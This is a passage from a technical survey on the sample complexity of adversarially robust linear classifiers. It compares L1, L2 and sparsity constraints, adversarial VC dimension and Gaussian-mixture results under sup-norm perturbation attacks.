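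A sparser rule does not make the L1 limit worth imposing if the rule has to work on every possible image. The pixels on each side are interchangeable, so averaging a rule's weights over each side never lowers its worst score or raises its L1 norm. The flat rule therefore has the smallest L1 norm of any rule that achieves this margin.

In the second problem, ten pixels decide the label. Five are white in a positive image and the other five in a negative one. Each image's remaining 95 white pixels fall at random elsewhere. The natural rule now has ten weights of size c, and its attacked score is 5c − 10εc. The table gives the number of examples at which the first term of the bound reaches 0.1.

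| Pixels that matter | d | ε | L1 limit | L2 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 784 | 0 | 362,000 | 3,100 |
| All | 784 | 0.1 | 8.2 million | 110,000 |
| Ten | 784 | 0 | 24,000 | 16,000 |
| Ten | 784 | 0.1 | 39,000 | 41,000 |
| Ten | 784 | 0.3 | 171,000 | 339,000 |
| Ten | 150,528 | 0.1 | 66,000 | 595,000 |

These counts come from a loose guarantee, and real learners would probably need far fewer examples, so the comparison between columns is more informative. For the ten-pixel rule, the L2 limit is slightly better without an attack, the two are nearly equal at ε = 0.1, and the L1 limit requires half as many examples as the L2 limit at ε = 0.3. In the larger image, the L1 limit requires a ninth as many.

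The same formulas give a break-even point for a rule with s equal weights and inputs with k white pixels. The L1 bound is smaller when

s < ( (√k + ε√d) / (√(2·ln(2d)) + ε) )²

With d = 784 and k = 100, the right-hand side is about 7 at ε = 0, 11 at ε = 0.1 and 20 at ε = 0.3. A stronger attack makes the L1 limit worthwhile for denser rules, but in images of this size it is still worthwhile only if the rule uses very few of the pixels.

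The table also shows that robustness requires more examples under either limit. For the ten-pixel rule under the L1 limit, going from no attack to ε = 0.3 multiplies the number of examples by 7.3. Most of that increase comes from the lost margin. The attack reduces the score from 5c to 2c, so the weights have to be 2.5 times as large to bring it back to 1, which alone multiplies the number of examples by 6.25. The attack's own term in the bound, which carries the dimension penalty under an L2 limit, adds only another 16%.

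The last row assumes that the irrelevant white pixels are scattered over the whole large image. If they always fell within the same 784 positions, every other pixel would be black in every image. The learner would set the weights on those black pixels to zero, because nonzero weights there would raise the norm and help the attacker without adding to any score. The effective dimension would then be 784, and the L2 figure would return to 41,000. Counting coordinates can therefore overstate the penalty when many of them are never used.

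### Exact errors for Gaussian inputs

*On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis et al., 2026) calculates the errors for one family of data rather than bounding them. The inputs have independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and the label is the sign of ⟨w\*, x⟩, with no noise in the plotted comparisons. The learner runs adversarial training with the logistic loss plus a penalty λ·Σⱼ|wⱼ|^r, where r = 1 gives the L1 penalty and r = 2 the squared L2 penalty. The number of examples n and the dimension d both go to infinity while n/d stays fixed.

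In this model the attack has to shrink as the dimension grows. The score ⟨w, x⟩ has a standard deviation of ‖w‖₂, but an attacker who can move each coordinate by a fixed amount can shift the score by that amount times ‖w‖₁. For dense weights, ‖w‖₁ is larger than ‖w‖₂ by a factor of order √d. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore limit the change per coordinate to ε/√d. They use ε = 0.2 at d = 1,000, which allows a change of about 0.006 to coordinates with a typical size of 1.

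They split the robust error into two parts. The standard error is the usual one, and the boundary error is the probability that the classifier is right about an input but an attacker can make it wrong. Both follow from a few averages over the learned weights:

standard error = (angle between w and w\*) / π

boundary error = probability that the prediction is right and the score is within εF standard deviations of zero, where F = ‖w‖₁ / (√d·‖w‖₂)

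F measures how evenly the weights are spread. It is 1 for a flat vector, about 0.80 for weights drawn from a Gaussian, and 1/√d for a single nonzero weight. So the L1 norm matters here, as it did in the bounds, but only relative to the L2 norm. Vilucchio and colleagues find the averages for a given penalty by solving a small system of equations numerically, and the results agree with simulations at d = 1,000.

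With λ tuned separately for each penalty, L1 gives lower robust error than L2 when ε is large and n/d is small, while L2 does better when the attack is weak or data are more plentiful. For n/d between 0.1 and 1 and ε up to about 0.5, L1's advantage is at most about 10 percentage points and L2's is at most about 4.

At n/d = 1, Vilucchio and colleagues varied the penalty exponent r in small steps and found that the value giving the lowest robust error falls smoothly from 2 to 1 as ε grows, so the best penalty for medium-sized attacks lies between L2 and L1. This fits the earlier observation that for a fixed dimension the penalty grows gradually as p moves away from 1. They also tried attacks in other norms at n/d = 0.1. As ε grows, the best exponent approaches 2 for Euclidean attacks and 3 for L3/2 attacks, and an exponent of 3 favours weights even more evenly spread than L2 does. As in the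 bounds, the best penalty for a strong attack uses the dual of the attack's norm.

### Why L1 can win when the true rule is dense

The result depends on what w\* looks like. The theory covers any prior that draws the coordinates of w\* independently with finite variance, and the appendix works out two examples, Gaussian weights and sparse binary weights. The settings listed for the figures don't include the prior, but it was probably Gaussian, because Vilucchio and colleagues expected L2 to be best at ε = 0 and the best exponent starts near 2. If so, L1 performs best under strong attacks in these comparisons even though the true rule is dense.

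How can a sparse classifier beat a dense one at learning a dense rule? Many of the inputs lie very close to the boundary, so even w\* itself fails under attack. With Gaussian weights its standard error is zero, but the formulas above give it a robust error of 13% at ε = 0.2 and 37% at ε = 0.6. Now set the smaller half of its weights to zero:

| Classifier | F | Standard error | Robust error, ε = 0.2 | Robust error, ε = 0.6 |
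|---|---|---|---|---|
| w\* | 0.80 | 0% | 13% | 37% |
| w\* without its smaller half | 0.66 | 9% | 15% | 31% |

Dropping the small weights does more harm than good against the weak attack but helps overall against the strong one. This calculation uses no training data, so the improvement at ε = 0.6 comes from a change in which classifier is best, not from learning with fewer examples.

The bound in the previous case analysis can't explain this effect because it requires w\* to have a safe margin on every attacked example. Gaussian inputs violate that requirement for any ε above zero.

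### Is the gain useful when data are very scarce?

L1's advantage is clearest as n/d goes to zero. Vilucchio and colleagues found that the boundary error then vanishes roughly as √(n/d) under the L1 penalty, but approaches a positive constant under the L2 and L3 penalties. These findings rest on power laws fitted to numerical solutions at ε = 0.3 rather than on a proof. The L1 rate makes sense because L1-penalized training on n examples has a solution with at most n nonzero weights, and F for such a vector is at most √(n/d).

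But the standard error approaches 50% in the same limit, whatever the penalty. For example, the simple classifier that adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, has a standard error of about 47% at n/d = 0.01, 42% at 0.1 and 29% at 1. If its weights are spread like Gaussian draws, its robust error at ε = 0.2 is about 49% when n/d = 0.1. With even less data, the robust error rises towards 56%, because the attacker can flip some of the predictions that were correct by chance. The L1 penalty prevents this rise and brings the robust error towards 50% instead. A classifier that gives every input the same label also has a robust error of 50%, without using any training data.

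The fits even suggest that L1 learns less about the true rule than L2 when n/d is very small. The cosine of the angle between w and w\* falls roughly as (n/d)^0.91 under L1 and as (n/d)^0.50 under L2, so reducing n/d from 0.1 to 0.01 would divide it by about 8 under L1 and by about 3 under L2. The L1 classifier's advantage at very small n/d is therefore of little practical use. The comparison at n/d = 1 is more relevant because the classifiers have learned something there, with robust errors from about 25% to 45%, but L1 is the best choice only for the stronger attacks.

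Vilucchio and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to tell MNIST zeros from ones under sup-norm attacks. The L1 penalty did best, as the theory predicts for strong attacks, and the classifiers did much better than chance. This is still weak evidence, because all the error rates were around 1% or lower on 1,000 test images, so the penalties' error counts differ by only a handful of images. They also used λ = 0.001 for every penalty, although the same λ doesn't mean the same strength when r changes.

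### Structured inputs

Real inputs don't have independent coordinates of equal importance. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2025) derives exact errors for structured inputs and attacks, but only with an L2 penalty. Vilucchio and colleagues extended this to other penalties for attacks with a limit on a weighted Euclidean length √(Σⱼ cⱼδⱼ²), where δⱼ is the change to coordinate j. A coordinate with a large cⱼ is hard to change. If the penalty is Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ², making aⱼ proportional to 1/cⱼ best controls the attack's part of the bound, so the learner should put the heaviest penalty on the weights of coordinates that are easy to change.

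In the test, half the coordinates had c = 1 and the other half had c = 2.5, and both halves were equally informative about the label. The matched penalty gave a lower robust error than a plain L2 penalty, and the gap widened as ε grew. But most of the plotted errors lie between 45% and 60%, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one at very small n/d.

The same reasoning applies to sup-norm attacks, although the test doesn't involve them. If an attacker can move each coordinate j by at most εⱼ, the score can fall by up to Σⱼ εⱼ|wⱼ|, so the matching limit is on this weighted L1 norm. An ordinary L1 limit matches the attack only if the attacker can change every coordinate by the same amount.

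### Attacks that leave the true label alone

The rule w\* has a robust error of 37% even though it defines the labels. An attacker can make it "wrong" only by moving an input across the true boundary, which counts as an error because robust error still uses the old label. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, study attacks that leave the true score ⟨w\*, x⟩ unchanged, which they call consistent.

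A consistent sup-norm attack can flip the prediction of w on x if and only if

ε · min over μ of ‖w − μw\*‖₁ ≥ |⟨w, x⟩|

where ε is once more the change allowed per coordinate. Without the restriction, the left side would be ε‖w‖₁. What matters now is the L1 distance from w to the nearest multiple of w\*, which is never more than ‖w‖₁. The paper concludes that an L1 penalty helps here too, because it limits an upper bound on that distance.

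This argument is weaker when w\* is dense. A learner that recovers w\* exactly has a distance of zero and is immune to every consistent attack, even if its L1 norm is large. An L1 penalty strong enough to remove small weights moves the learner away from that solution. For Gaussian inputs, the paper shows that the consistent robust error equals the ordinary robust error with ε multiplied by the ratio of the distance to ‖w‖₁. Removing the smaller half of the weights in w\* gives a classifier with a ratio of about 0.26. At ε = 0.6 in the rescaled units, this classifier has a consistent robust error of about 13%, compared with zero for w\*. Under the ordinary definition, the sparser classifier had the lower error, 31% compared with 37%.

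A user would want to measure the error from all changes that preserve the label, which lies between the two measures. The consistent measure leaves out harmless changes that alter the true score but not the label, while the ordinary measure includes changes that turn one class into the other. For a dense rule, whether sparsity helps against a strong attack can depend on where the error from label-preserving changes falls between these two measures.

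The same paper also studies classifiers trained on transformed features of hidden variables rather than on raw inputs. In this model, having more features than examples or hidden variables can raise or lower vulnerability, depending on the error measure and the regime. This result does not address the choice between L1 and L2 penalties, which Vilucchio, Tsilivis and their co-authors left open for nonlinear models such as random features.

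## Is a small L1 norm the same as few nonzero weights?

A small L1 norm and a small number of nonzero weights are different properties, although they went together in the previous section, where the sparse rules had s equal weights and zeros elsewhere. The vector (100, 0, …, 0) has one nonzero weight and an L1 norm of 100, while a vector of 784 weights of 1/784 has an L1 norm of 1 and no zeros. Argyriou, Foygel and Srebro (2012), in *Sparse Prediction with the k-Support Norm*, caution that the L1 norm is the best convex substitute for the number of nonzero weights only when the scale of the weights is fixed.

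Multiplying the weight vector w by a positive constant doesn't change any prediction, with or without an attack. An L1 limit on its own therefore excludes no classifier, because the learner can shrink any w until it meets the limit. The limit rules out classifiers only when combined with a required margin or a fixed L2 norm. A limit on the number of nonzero weights needs no such condition, because rescaling w doesn't change that number.

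The ratio (‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂)², which is dF² in terms of the previous section's F, doesn't change when w is rescaled. It equals s for s equal nonzero weights and is smaller than s for s unequal ones, so it serves as an effective number of weights. If wⱼ = 1/j and d = 784, every weight is nonzero but the effective number is only about 32. A sup-norm attacker can therefore lower the score only as much as for 32 equal weights with the same L2 norm. Most of that drop comes from the weights after the ten largest. Setting them to zero cuts the L1 norm from 7.2 to 2.9 but the L2 norm by only 3%.

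### What a count limit does to the norm bound

Suppose w is nonzero only on a set S of s coordinates. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

‖w‖₁ = Σ over j in S of 1·|wⱼ| ≤ √s · ‖w‖₂

with equality when the s weights have equal size. If the learner allows at most s nonzero weights and ‖w‖₂ ≤ W, the largest L1 norm in the class is W√s instead of W√d. The earlier derivation of the complexity under attack still works. The best match with the random signs is now W times the L2 norm of the s largest entries of (|u| − v)₊, and the same steps lead to

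Rad′ ≤ Rad + ½ · εW·√(s/n)

The lower bound changes in the same way, and its term for the attack no longer contains a power of d. Limiting the L1 norm to W√s gives the same extra term, so as far as the attack is concerned, limiting the number of nonzero weights is an indirect way to limit the L1 norm.

The dimension does appear in the ordinary part, because the learner has to choose the support, the set of coordinates with nonzero weights. Rad is W/n times the average L2 norm of the s largest entries of Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ. If the inputs have coordinates between −1 and 1 and the support is known in advance, Rad is at most W√(s/n). A learner that can choose any support can pick the s entries that happen to be largest, so it fits noise better.

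Plan and Vershynin (2012), in *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression*, work out the price of this freedom for independent Gaussian entries with standard deviation 1. The L2 norm of any fixed set of s entries averages at most √s, and the probability that it exceeds its average by t is at most exp(−t²/2). There are at most (ed/s)^s possible supports, where e ≈ 2.718. The largest norm over all of them therefore averages at most

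√s + √( 2s·ln(ed/s) )

For s = 10 and d = 784 this is 13.5, compared with 3.2 for a known support and 28 for all 784 entries. For d = 150,528 it rises only to 17.7, while the figure for all entries rises to 388. The number of examples in the guarantee thus grows as s·log(d/s), with the logarithm arising because the learner must find out which coordinates matter.

### VC dimension under attack

Another kind of guarantee uses the VC dimension instead of norms. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way, or "shatter". Straight lines in the plane can split three points that are not in a row in all eight ways, but they can't split any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3. Linear classifiers that predict the sign of ⟨w, x⟩ − b have VC dimension d + 1, or d without the threshold b.

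*PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) extends the definition of VC dimension to attacks. It counts a classifier as "always wrong" on any input that the attacker can push across its boundary. The adversarial VC dimension is the size of the largest set of labelled examples on which the class can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers. Linear classifiers with a threshold still have dimension d + 1 under any norm-bounded attack.

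The proof starts by rescaling each classifier so that ‖w‖₁ = 1. Under a sup-norm attack of size ε, the classifier then labels example i correctly exactly when yᵢ(⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − b) > ε. A classifier's scores on the m examples form a vector that depends linearly on the d + 1 numbers in w and b, so all such vectors lie in a subspace of dimension at most d + 1. If m > d + 1, some nonzero vector z is perpendicular to this subspace, and we can choose its sign so that its entries sum to at least zero.

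No classifier in the class is right where z is positive and wrong everywhere else. If one were, subtracting ε from each of its scores would give a vector with a positive inner product with z. But the scores' own inner product with z is zero, so the result is −ε times the sum of z's entries, which is never positive. The class therefore can't produce every pattern on m examples. In the other direction, the class still shatters d + 1 suitably placed points if they are far enough apart that changes of size ε don't matter.

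An attacker who can change k of the coordinates by any amount lowers the dimension to d + 1 − k. Any classifier that puts weight on those coordinates always fails, so only classifiers that ignore them are useful.

Cullina and colleagues also showed how many examples are enough, in terms of the adversarial VC dimension D. Given on the order of (D·log(D/t) + log(1/δ))/t² examples, the classifier with the fewest robust errors on the sample has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a robust error within t of the best in the class. The attack can raise that best error, but for linear classifiers it doesn't raise D.

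This is a property of linear classifiers and not a general law. Cullina and colleagues construct a class on the grid of integer points in d dimensions, in which each classifier labels a single point +1 and all others −1. No classifier can label two points +1, so the VC dimension is 1. Under a sup-norm attack of size 1, a classifier fails on every negative example next to its special point. By moving that point around, the class can produce all 2^d patterns of errors on d well-chosen negative examples, so the adversarial dimension is at least d. (The distribution-free result of Hanneke and Shaeiri still covers this class, because their learner may combine several classifiers by vote.)

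### Counting supports

What is the VC dimension of linear classifiers with at most s nonzero weights and no threshold? For a fixed support, the classifier works in s dimensions, and Sauer's lemma, a standard counting result, says that it can label m points in at most (em/s)^s ways. With at most (ed/s)^s supports, the whole class produces at most (ed/s)^s · (em/s)^s labellings. Shattering m points takes 2^m of them, so

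m ≤ s·log₂(ed/s) + s·log₂(em/s)

Since m can't exceed d, the second term is no larger than the first, so the VC dimension is at most 2s·log₂(ed/s). *High-dimensional classification by sparse logistic regression* (Abramovich and Grinshtein, 2017) states this bound and a lower bound of s·log₂(2d/s).

The lower bound is easiest to see for s = 1. Suppose each of d = 2^(m−1) coordinates has a different pattern of signs on m points, and no pattern is the reverse of another. Every labelling then matches some coordinate or its negative, so classifiers with one nonzero weight can label these m = log₂(2d) points in every possible way. The logarithm therefore comes from the choice of support, and no proof can remove it.

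With s = 10 and d = 784, the dimension lies between 73 and 155, compared with 784 for dense classifiers. At d = 150,528 it lies between 149 and 306, so both bounds only about double with 192 times as many coordinates. But the reduction disappears quickly as s grows, and beyond about 84 nonzero weights out of 784, the upper bound is no lower than 784.

The attack doesn't change this count either. Changing a coordinate with zero weight doesn't affect the classifier's output, so the argument of Cullina and colleagues applies within each support, and the rest of the counting is the same. The adversarial VC dimension of s-sparse linear classifiers is therefore at most 2s·log₂(ed/s) for every ε.

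### Why the two kinds of bound disagree

The dimension penalty appears in bounds based on norms but not in those based on VC dimension. The table adds sparse classifiers to that comparison and gives the orders of growth for inputs with coordinates between −1 and 1 and Euclidean length at most B.

| Class | Ordinary bound | Added by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All linear classifiers, VC | √(d/n) | nothing |
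| ‖w‖₂ ≤ W | WB/√n | εW√(d/n) |
| s-sparse, VC | √(s·log(d/s)/n) | nothing |
| s-sparse and ‖w‖₂ ≤ W | W√(s·log(d/s)/n) | εW√(s/n) |

The VC bound depends on the full dimension d even without an attack. The L2 bound can avoid this dependence when the inputs have small norms and the margin is large, but an attack reintroduces it. Yin and colleagues explain the difference by noting that VC dimension usually depends on the number of parameters, while Rademacher complexity usually depends on the norms of the weights and the data.

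*Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) proves that the penalty isn't just an artefact of one kind of bound, because no learning algorithm avoids it on all the distributions the paper considers. Some linear rule classifies each of these distributions perfectly even under attack, and each has a diameter at most a constant multiple of its Euclidean margin. The maximum-margin classifier, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the training points, has an expected standard error of order 1/n on all of them. But for any learning algorithm and any n, the expected robust error is at least of order d/n on at least one of them. This lower bound holds for sup-norm attacks and for every Lp attack with p above 1. To be robust, the learner has to locate the boundary precisely, which takes enough examples close to the margin.

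Like the Gaussian problem of Schmidt and colleagues, this is compatible with the result of Cullina and colleagues because the large margin makes the ordinary task easy, whereas a VC bound has to cover the hardest distribution. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that the explicit dependence on d disappears if the classes are further apart than robustness requires. If the robust rule still has a margin of γ after the attack, and the inputs have diameter Δ, their algorithm has a robust error of order Δ²/(γ²n).

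Limiting the number of nonzero weights can help in the harder case. If some s-sparse rule is perfectly robust, a learner that finds an s-sparse classifier with no robust errors on the sample has a robust error of order s·log(d/s)/n, up to a factor of log n. For small s this is far below d/n, so the distributions used to prove the lower bound can't all have very sparse robust rules. Enforcing sparsity here reduces the number of examples needed, not just a bound on it, provided that a sparse robust rule exists and the learner can find it.

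### Why learners limit the L1 norm instead

Trying every support to find the best s-sparse classifier is feasible only in small problems. There are about 2 × 10²² ways to choose 10 pixels out of 784, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 700 million years. A better search method can't avoid the difficulty in general. Yi and Li (2026) proved in *Relax-and-Sparsify Approximation Algorithms for Sparse Ridge Regression* that least squares with an L2 penalty and an exact limit on the number of nonzero weights is NP-hard, even when the data matrix has rank 2. So no algorithm solves every case of that problem in polynomial time unless P = NP.

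The trouble is that s-sparse vectors don't form a convex set. The average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (½, ½), which has twice as many nonzero weights as either. Plan and Vershynin therefore replace the s-sparse vectors of L2 norm at most 1 with the convex set

‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 and ‖w‖₁ ≤ √s

The set of all w with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 and ‖w‖₁ ≤ √s contains every w with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 and at most s nonzero weights, by the Cauchy–Schwarz step above. Argyriou and colleagues showed that this set is larger than the smallest convex set containing those sparse vectors by a factor of less than √2, which corresponds to at most twice as many examples. The attack's term stays at ½ε√(s/n), since the largest L1 norm is still √s. Adversarial training also stays convex, because the hinge loss under attack, max(0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩ + ε‖w‖₁), is convex in w.

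The L2 limit is necessary here because if the learner knows only that each of the s nonzero weights is at most 1 in size, the L1 limit has to be s instead of √s. Argyriou and colleagues point out that the guarantee then requires on the order of s²·log d examples, whereas counting the nonzero weights exactly requires on the order of s·log d.

A convex limit on the weights doesn't guarantee a solution with only s nonzero weights, but the solution can come close. Yi and Li use the tightest convex substitute for that sparsity limit and show that it has an optimal solution with at most r + s − 1 nonzero weights, where r is the rank of the data. They then reduce that solution to s nonzero weights. The bound is informative for a few dozen patients with thousands of gene measurements each, since r is at most a few dozen, but not for 1,000 digit images, where r can be several hundred.

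Limiting the L1 norm instead of the number of nonzero weights can also reduce accuracy. Chen, Mazumdar and Yuan (2026), in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on One-Bit Compressed Sensing of Approximately Sparse Signals*, consider learning a weight vector of length 1 from n Gaussian inputs with noiseless labels and no attacker. They measure error as the distance between the learned and true vectors. If the true vector has at most s nonzero weights, the best achievable worst-case error falls as s/n, up to logarithmic factors. If it only satisfies ‖w‖₁ ≤ √s, the error falls as (s/n)^(1/3), because two allowed vectors that far apart can label every training input identically. Halving the error then takes eight times as many examples instead of twice as many.

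For these Gaussian inputs, an efficient algorithm that keeps only the s largest weights after each step achieves the faster rate without searching over supports. Learning with a limit on the number of nonzero weights is NP-hard in the worst case, but on well-behaved data a learner can sometimes enforce that limit directly.

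## Does a sparse mean remove the extra data cost in Gaussian mixtures?

Schmidt and colleagues found that, for a mixture of two Gaussians, the extra data needed for robustness grows as √d. This problem is simple enough that one can count the examples a learner needs directly, without relying on an upper bound. If the mean is sparse, so that only a few coordinates carry any signal, the growth can disappear, but only for a learner that sets the other weights to zero. Sparsity in the mean does not help a learner that keeps every weight.

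In this model the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yθ + σg

Here θ is the mean of the positive class, −θ is the mean of the negative class, and g is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. For a linear rule with weights w, the signed score y⟨w, x⟩ is Gaussian with mean ⟨w, θ⟩ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. A sup-norm attack lowers every score by ε‖w‖₁, so

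robust error = Φ( −(⟨w, θ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂) )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below t. For reference, Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(−1) is 16% and Φ(−2.33) is 1%. Setting ε = 0 gives the standard error. If ε‖w‖₁ is larger than ⟨w, θ⟩, the robust error is above 50%, which is worse than giving every input the same label.

The obvious learner uses the sample mean θ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ as its weights. Each coordinate of θ̂ equals the matching coordinate of the true mean plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/√n.

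### One example or √d examples

Schmidt and colleagues fix ‖θ‖₂ = √d, so that a typical entry of θ has size 1, and let the noise σ be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). Their first theorem shows that one example (x, y) is then enough for ordinary learning. With high probability, the linear classifier with weights w = yx has a standard classification error of at most 1%.

This works because noise in different coordinates mostly cancels in the inner product with θ. For w = θ + σg, ⟨w, θ⟩ is about d, while ‖w‖₂ is about σ√d when σ is large. The ratio in the formula is then about √d/σ², which exceeds 2.33 when σ is below a suitable multiple of d^(1/4).

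The noise does not cancel in the L1 norm. When σ/√n is large compared with the entries of θ, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8·d·σ/√n, because the average absolute value of a standard Gaussian is √(2/π) ≈ 0.8. The attacker can reduce the margin by ε‖w‖₁, so the rule stays correct only if ε‖w‖₁ is below d, which requires n to exceed about 0.64·ε²σ². With σ² of order √d, this is of order ε²√d. The second theorem shows that for ε between ¼·d^(−1/4) and ¼, the sample mean has a robust error of at most 1% with high probability once n ≥ Cε²√d, for some constant C. For smaller ε, one example is enough here too.

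Could a better algorithm do with fewer? The third theorem says not by much. Draw θ at random with independent standard Gaussian entries and let σ = c₁d^(1/4). Then any learning algorithm, linear or not, has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d) whenever

n ≤ c₂ε²√d / log d

In the proof, the learner's best guess for θ after n examples is a shrunken sample mean m. Given those examples, a new positive example follows a Gaussian centred on m, and a new negative one follows a Gaussian centred on −m. If every entry of m is at most ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract m from each positive example and add it to each negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than chance. The entries of m have standard deviation √(n/(σ² + n)). The largest of d such entries is about √(2·ln d) times that, so it stays below ε until n reaches the order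 of ε²σ²/log d.

The attacker in this argument makes the same change to every input in a class and doesn't need to know which classifier it is attacking. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the bound therefore also holds if nobody alters individual inputs but the class means move by up to ε between training and testing.

The theorem covers every algorithm, but only for this kind of data. In a second model, each coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more often than not. Robust linear classifiers again need about √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. But rounding each attacked coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any attack with ε < 1, and a rule learned from one example is then robust. Schmidt and colleagues suspect that this is why MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, is easy to defend. Adding a fixed thresholding layer to a network greatly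 reduced the number of MNIST images it needed to become robust, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

The Gaussian lower bound also depends on how θ is chosen. Independent standard Gaussian entries make a dense mean, and the learner has no other information about it. Schmidt and colleagues note that an algorithm with prior information about θ could escape the bound, and knowing that θ is sparse is information of that kind. (Unlabelled data is another way out, since it can bring the number of labelled examples back to what ordinary learning requires.)

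### The signal that survives the attack

Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, measure how much of θ is left after an attack. The attacker can move the two class means towards each other by up to ε in each coordinate. An entry θⱼ larger than ε shrinks by ε, and a smaller one disappears. What remains is the soft-thresholded mean

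η_ε(θ)ⱼ = sign(θⱼ) · (|θⱼ| − ε)₊

Dan and colleagues define the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio for general noise and general attacks. With equal independent noise and a sup-norm attack it is r = 2‖η_ε(θ)‖₂/σ, and without an attack it is the usual ratio 2‖θ‖₂/σ. The lowest robust error that any classifier can reach is

Φ(−r/2) = Φ( −‖η_ε(θ)‖₂ / σ )

a result they restate from Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal. No classifier can do better, because after the shift the learner faces an ordinary problem with means ±η_ε(θ), and this is the smallest standard error for that problem.

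An attack can remove very different amounts of signal from two means of the same length. Dan and colleagues take σ = 1 and ε = 6/√d and compare a flat mean, with every entry equal to 6/√d, with the sparse mean (6, 0, …, 0). Both have length 6, and without an attack, the best error is about 10⁻⁹ for each. The attack can cancel the flat mean completely, so no classifier beats chance. It can reduce the sparse mean's only nonzero entry by just 6/√d, and at d = 10,000 the best robust error is still about 10⁻⁹.

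Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022) prove in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* that the best robust linear rule, which reaches the minimum, has weights w = η_ε(θ). When the classes are equally common, the best w maximizes (⟨w, θ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁)/‖w‖₂. Each weight should have the same sign as its θⱼ, so the numerator is Σⱼ |wⱼ|·(|θⱼ| − ε). Coordinates with |θⱼ| below ε should get no weight, as in the calculation of the adversarial Rademacher complexity. On the remaining coordinates, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the numerator by ‖η_ε(θ)‖₂·‖w‖₂, with equality when w is proportional to η_ε(θ).

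Dobriban and colleagues also cover classes of unequal size, which only adds a threshold to the rule. For unequal classes, they prove that this rule is optimal among linear rules. If θ has a single nonzero entry and that entry is larger than ε, they prove that the rule is optimal among all classifiers, and it uses only that coordinate. For equal classes, the result of Bhagoji and colleagues already shows that soft-thresholding is optimal among all classifiers for any θ that keeps some signal under attack.

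These are statements about a learner who knows θ. For a learner with n examples, Dan and colleagues study the excess risk, which is the robust error minus the best possible robust error. Over all means and noise covariances with a given r, the worst-case excess risk of the best algorithm is of order

e^(−(1/8 + o(1))·r²) · d/n

where o(1) stands for a term that vanishes as r grows. An efficient learner reaches this rate by estimating the mean and covariance and putting them into the formula for the best rule. If the noise is known to be equal and independent, that amounts to soft-thresholding the sample mean by ε.

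The factor d/n is not itself a result of the attack. Dan and colleagues obtain the lower bound by showing that robust learning at ratio r is at least as hard as ordinary learning at ratio r, where the excess risk is already of order d/n. The attack does its damage by reducing r. At the same n, it multiplies the excess risk by roughly exp((‖θ‖₂² − ‖η_ε(θ)‖₂²)/(2σ²)) when the noise is equal and independent. (The printed version of this formula has the sign reversed.)

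A rate of d/n is not directly comparable to Schmidt and colleagues' √d because the two have different targets. The d/n rate is for excess risk, the gap between a classifier's error and the best possible error. Schmidt and colleagues require only 1% robust error, in a regime where the best possible robust error is far smaller, so their learner can reach its target with far fewer samples than it would need to estimate θ accurately.

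That learner, the plain sample mean, also generally doesn't reach the optimum, even with unlimited data, because its weights converge to θ and not to η_ε(θ). In one of Dan and colleagues' simulations, d = 50, σ = 1, ε = 0.1, and θ has one entry of 0.6 and 49 entries of 0.1. The attack can cancel every entry except the first, and the best robust error is Φ(−0.5), about 31%. Putting w = θ into the formula gives about 37%.

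### A mean with 100 useful coordinates

Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, and θ has 100 entries equal to 1 and 9,900 equal to 0. θ then has length 10, and the soft-thresholded mean has 100 entries of 0.5, so its length is 5. The best robust error is therefore Φ(−5), about 3 in 10 million.

A single example gives weights w = θ + g. Then ⟨w, θ⟩ is about 100 and ‖w‖₂ is about √(100 + 10,000) = 100.5, so the standard error is Φ(−0.995), or about 16%. But the L1 norm of w is about 8,000, so the attacker can lower the score by about 4,000, which makes the robust error essentially 100%.

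More data fixes the standard error quickly and the robust error very slowly. With n examples, the 9,900 useless coordinates contribute about 9,900 × 0.8/√n to the L1 norm, and the useful ones contribute about 100. To beat chance the sample mean needs

100 > 0.5 × (100 + 7,899/√n)

which means √n > 79, or about 6,200 examples. At that point the noise accounts for under 2% of the squared Euclidean length of w but for half of its L1 norm. With 100 examples, the sample mean has a standard error of about 10⁻¹² and still fails on practically every attacked input.

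More generally, if s entries equal μ > ε and the rest are zero, the sample mean beats chance when

n > (2/π) · ( εσ(d − s) / (sμ(μ − ε)) )²

For fixed s and μ, this requirement grows as the square of d once d is much larger than s. Adding another 10,000 coordinates of pure noise to the example would raise it from about 6,200 to about 25,000, even though the best robust rule would ignore those coordinates.

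Suppose the learner sets to zero every entry of the sample mean whose absolute value is below 0.5. At n = 100 the noise in each entry has standard deviation 0.1, so the threshold is five standard deviations from both 0 and 1. The chance that any of the 9,900 useless entries is kept is about 0.6%, and the chance that a useful one is removed is far smaller, so the learner nearly always keeps exactly the right 100 weights. In that case ⟨w, θ⟩ and ‖w‖₁ are both about 100, ‖w‖₂ is about 10.05, and the robust error is Φ(−50/10.05), or about 3.3 in 10 million, which is almost the best possible value.

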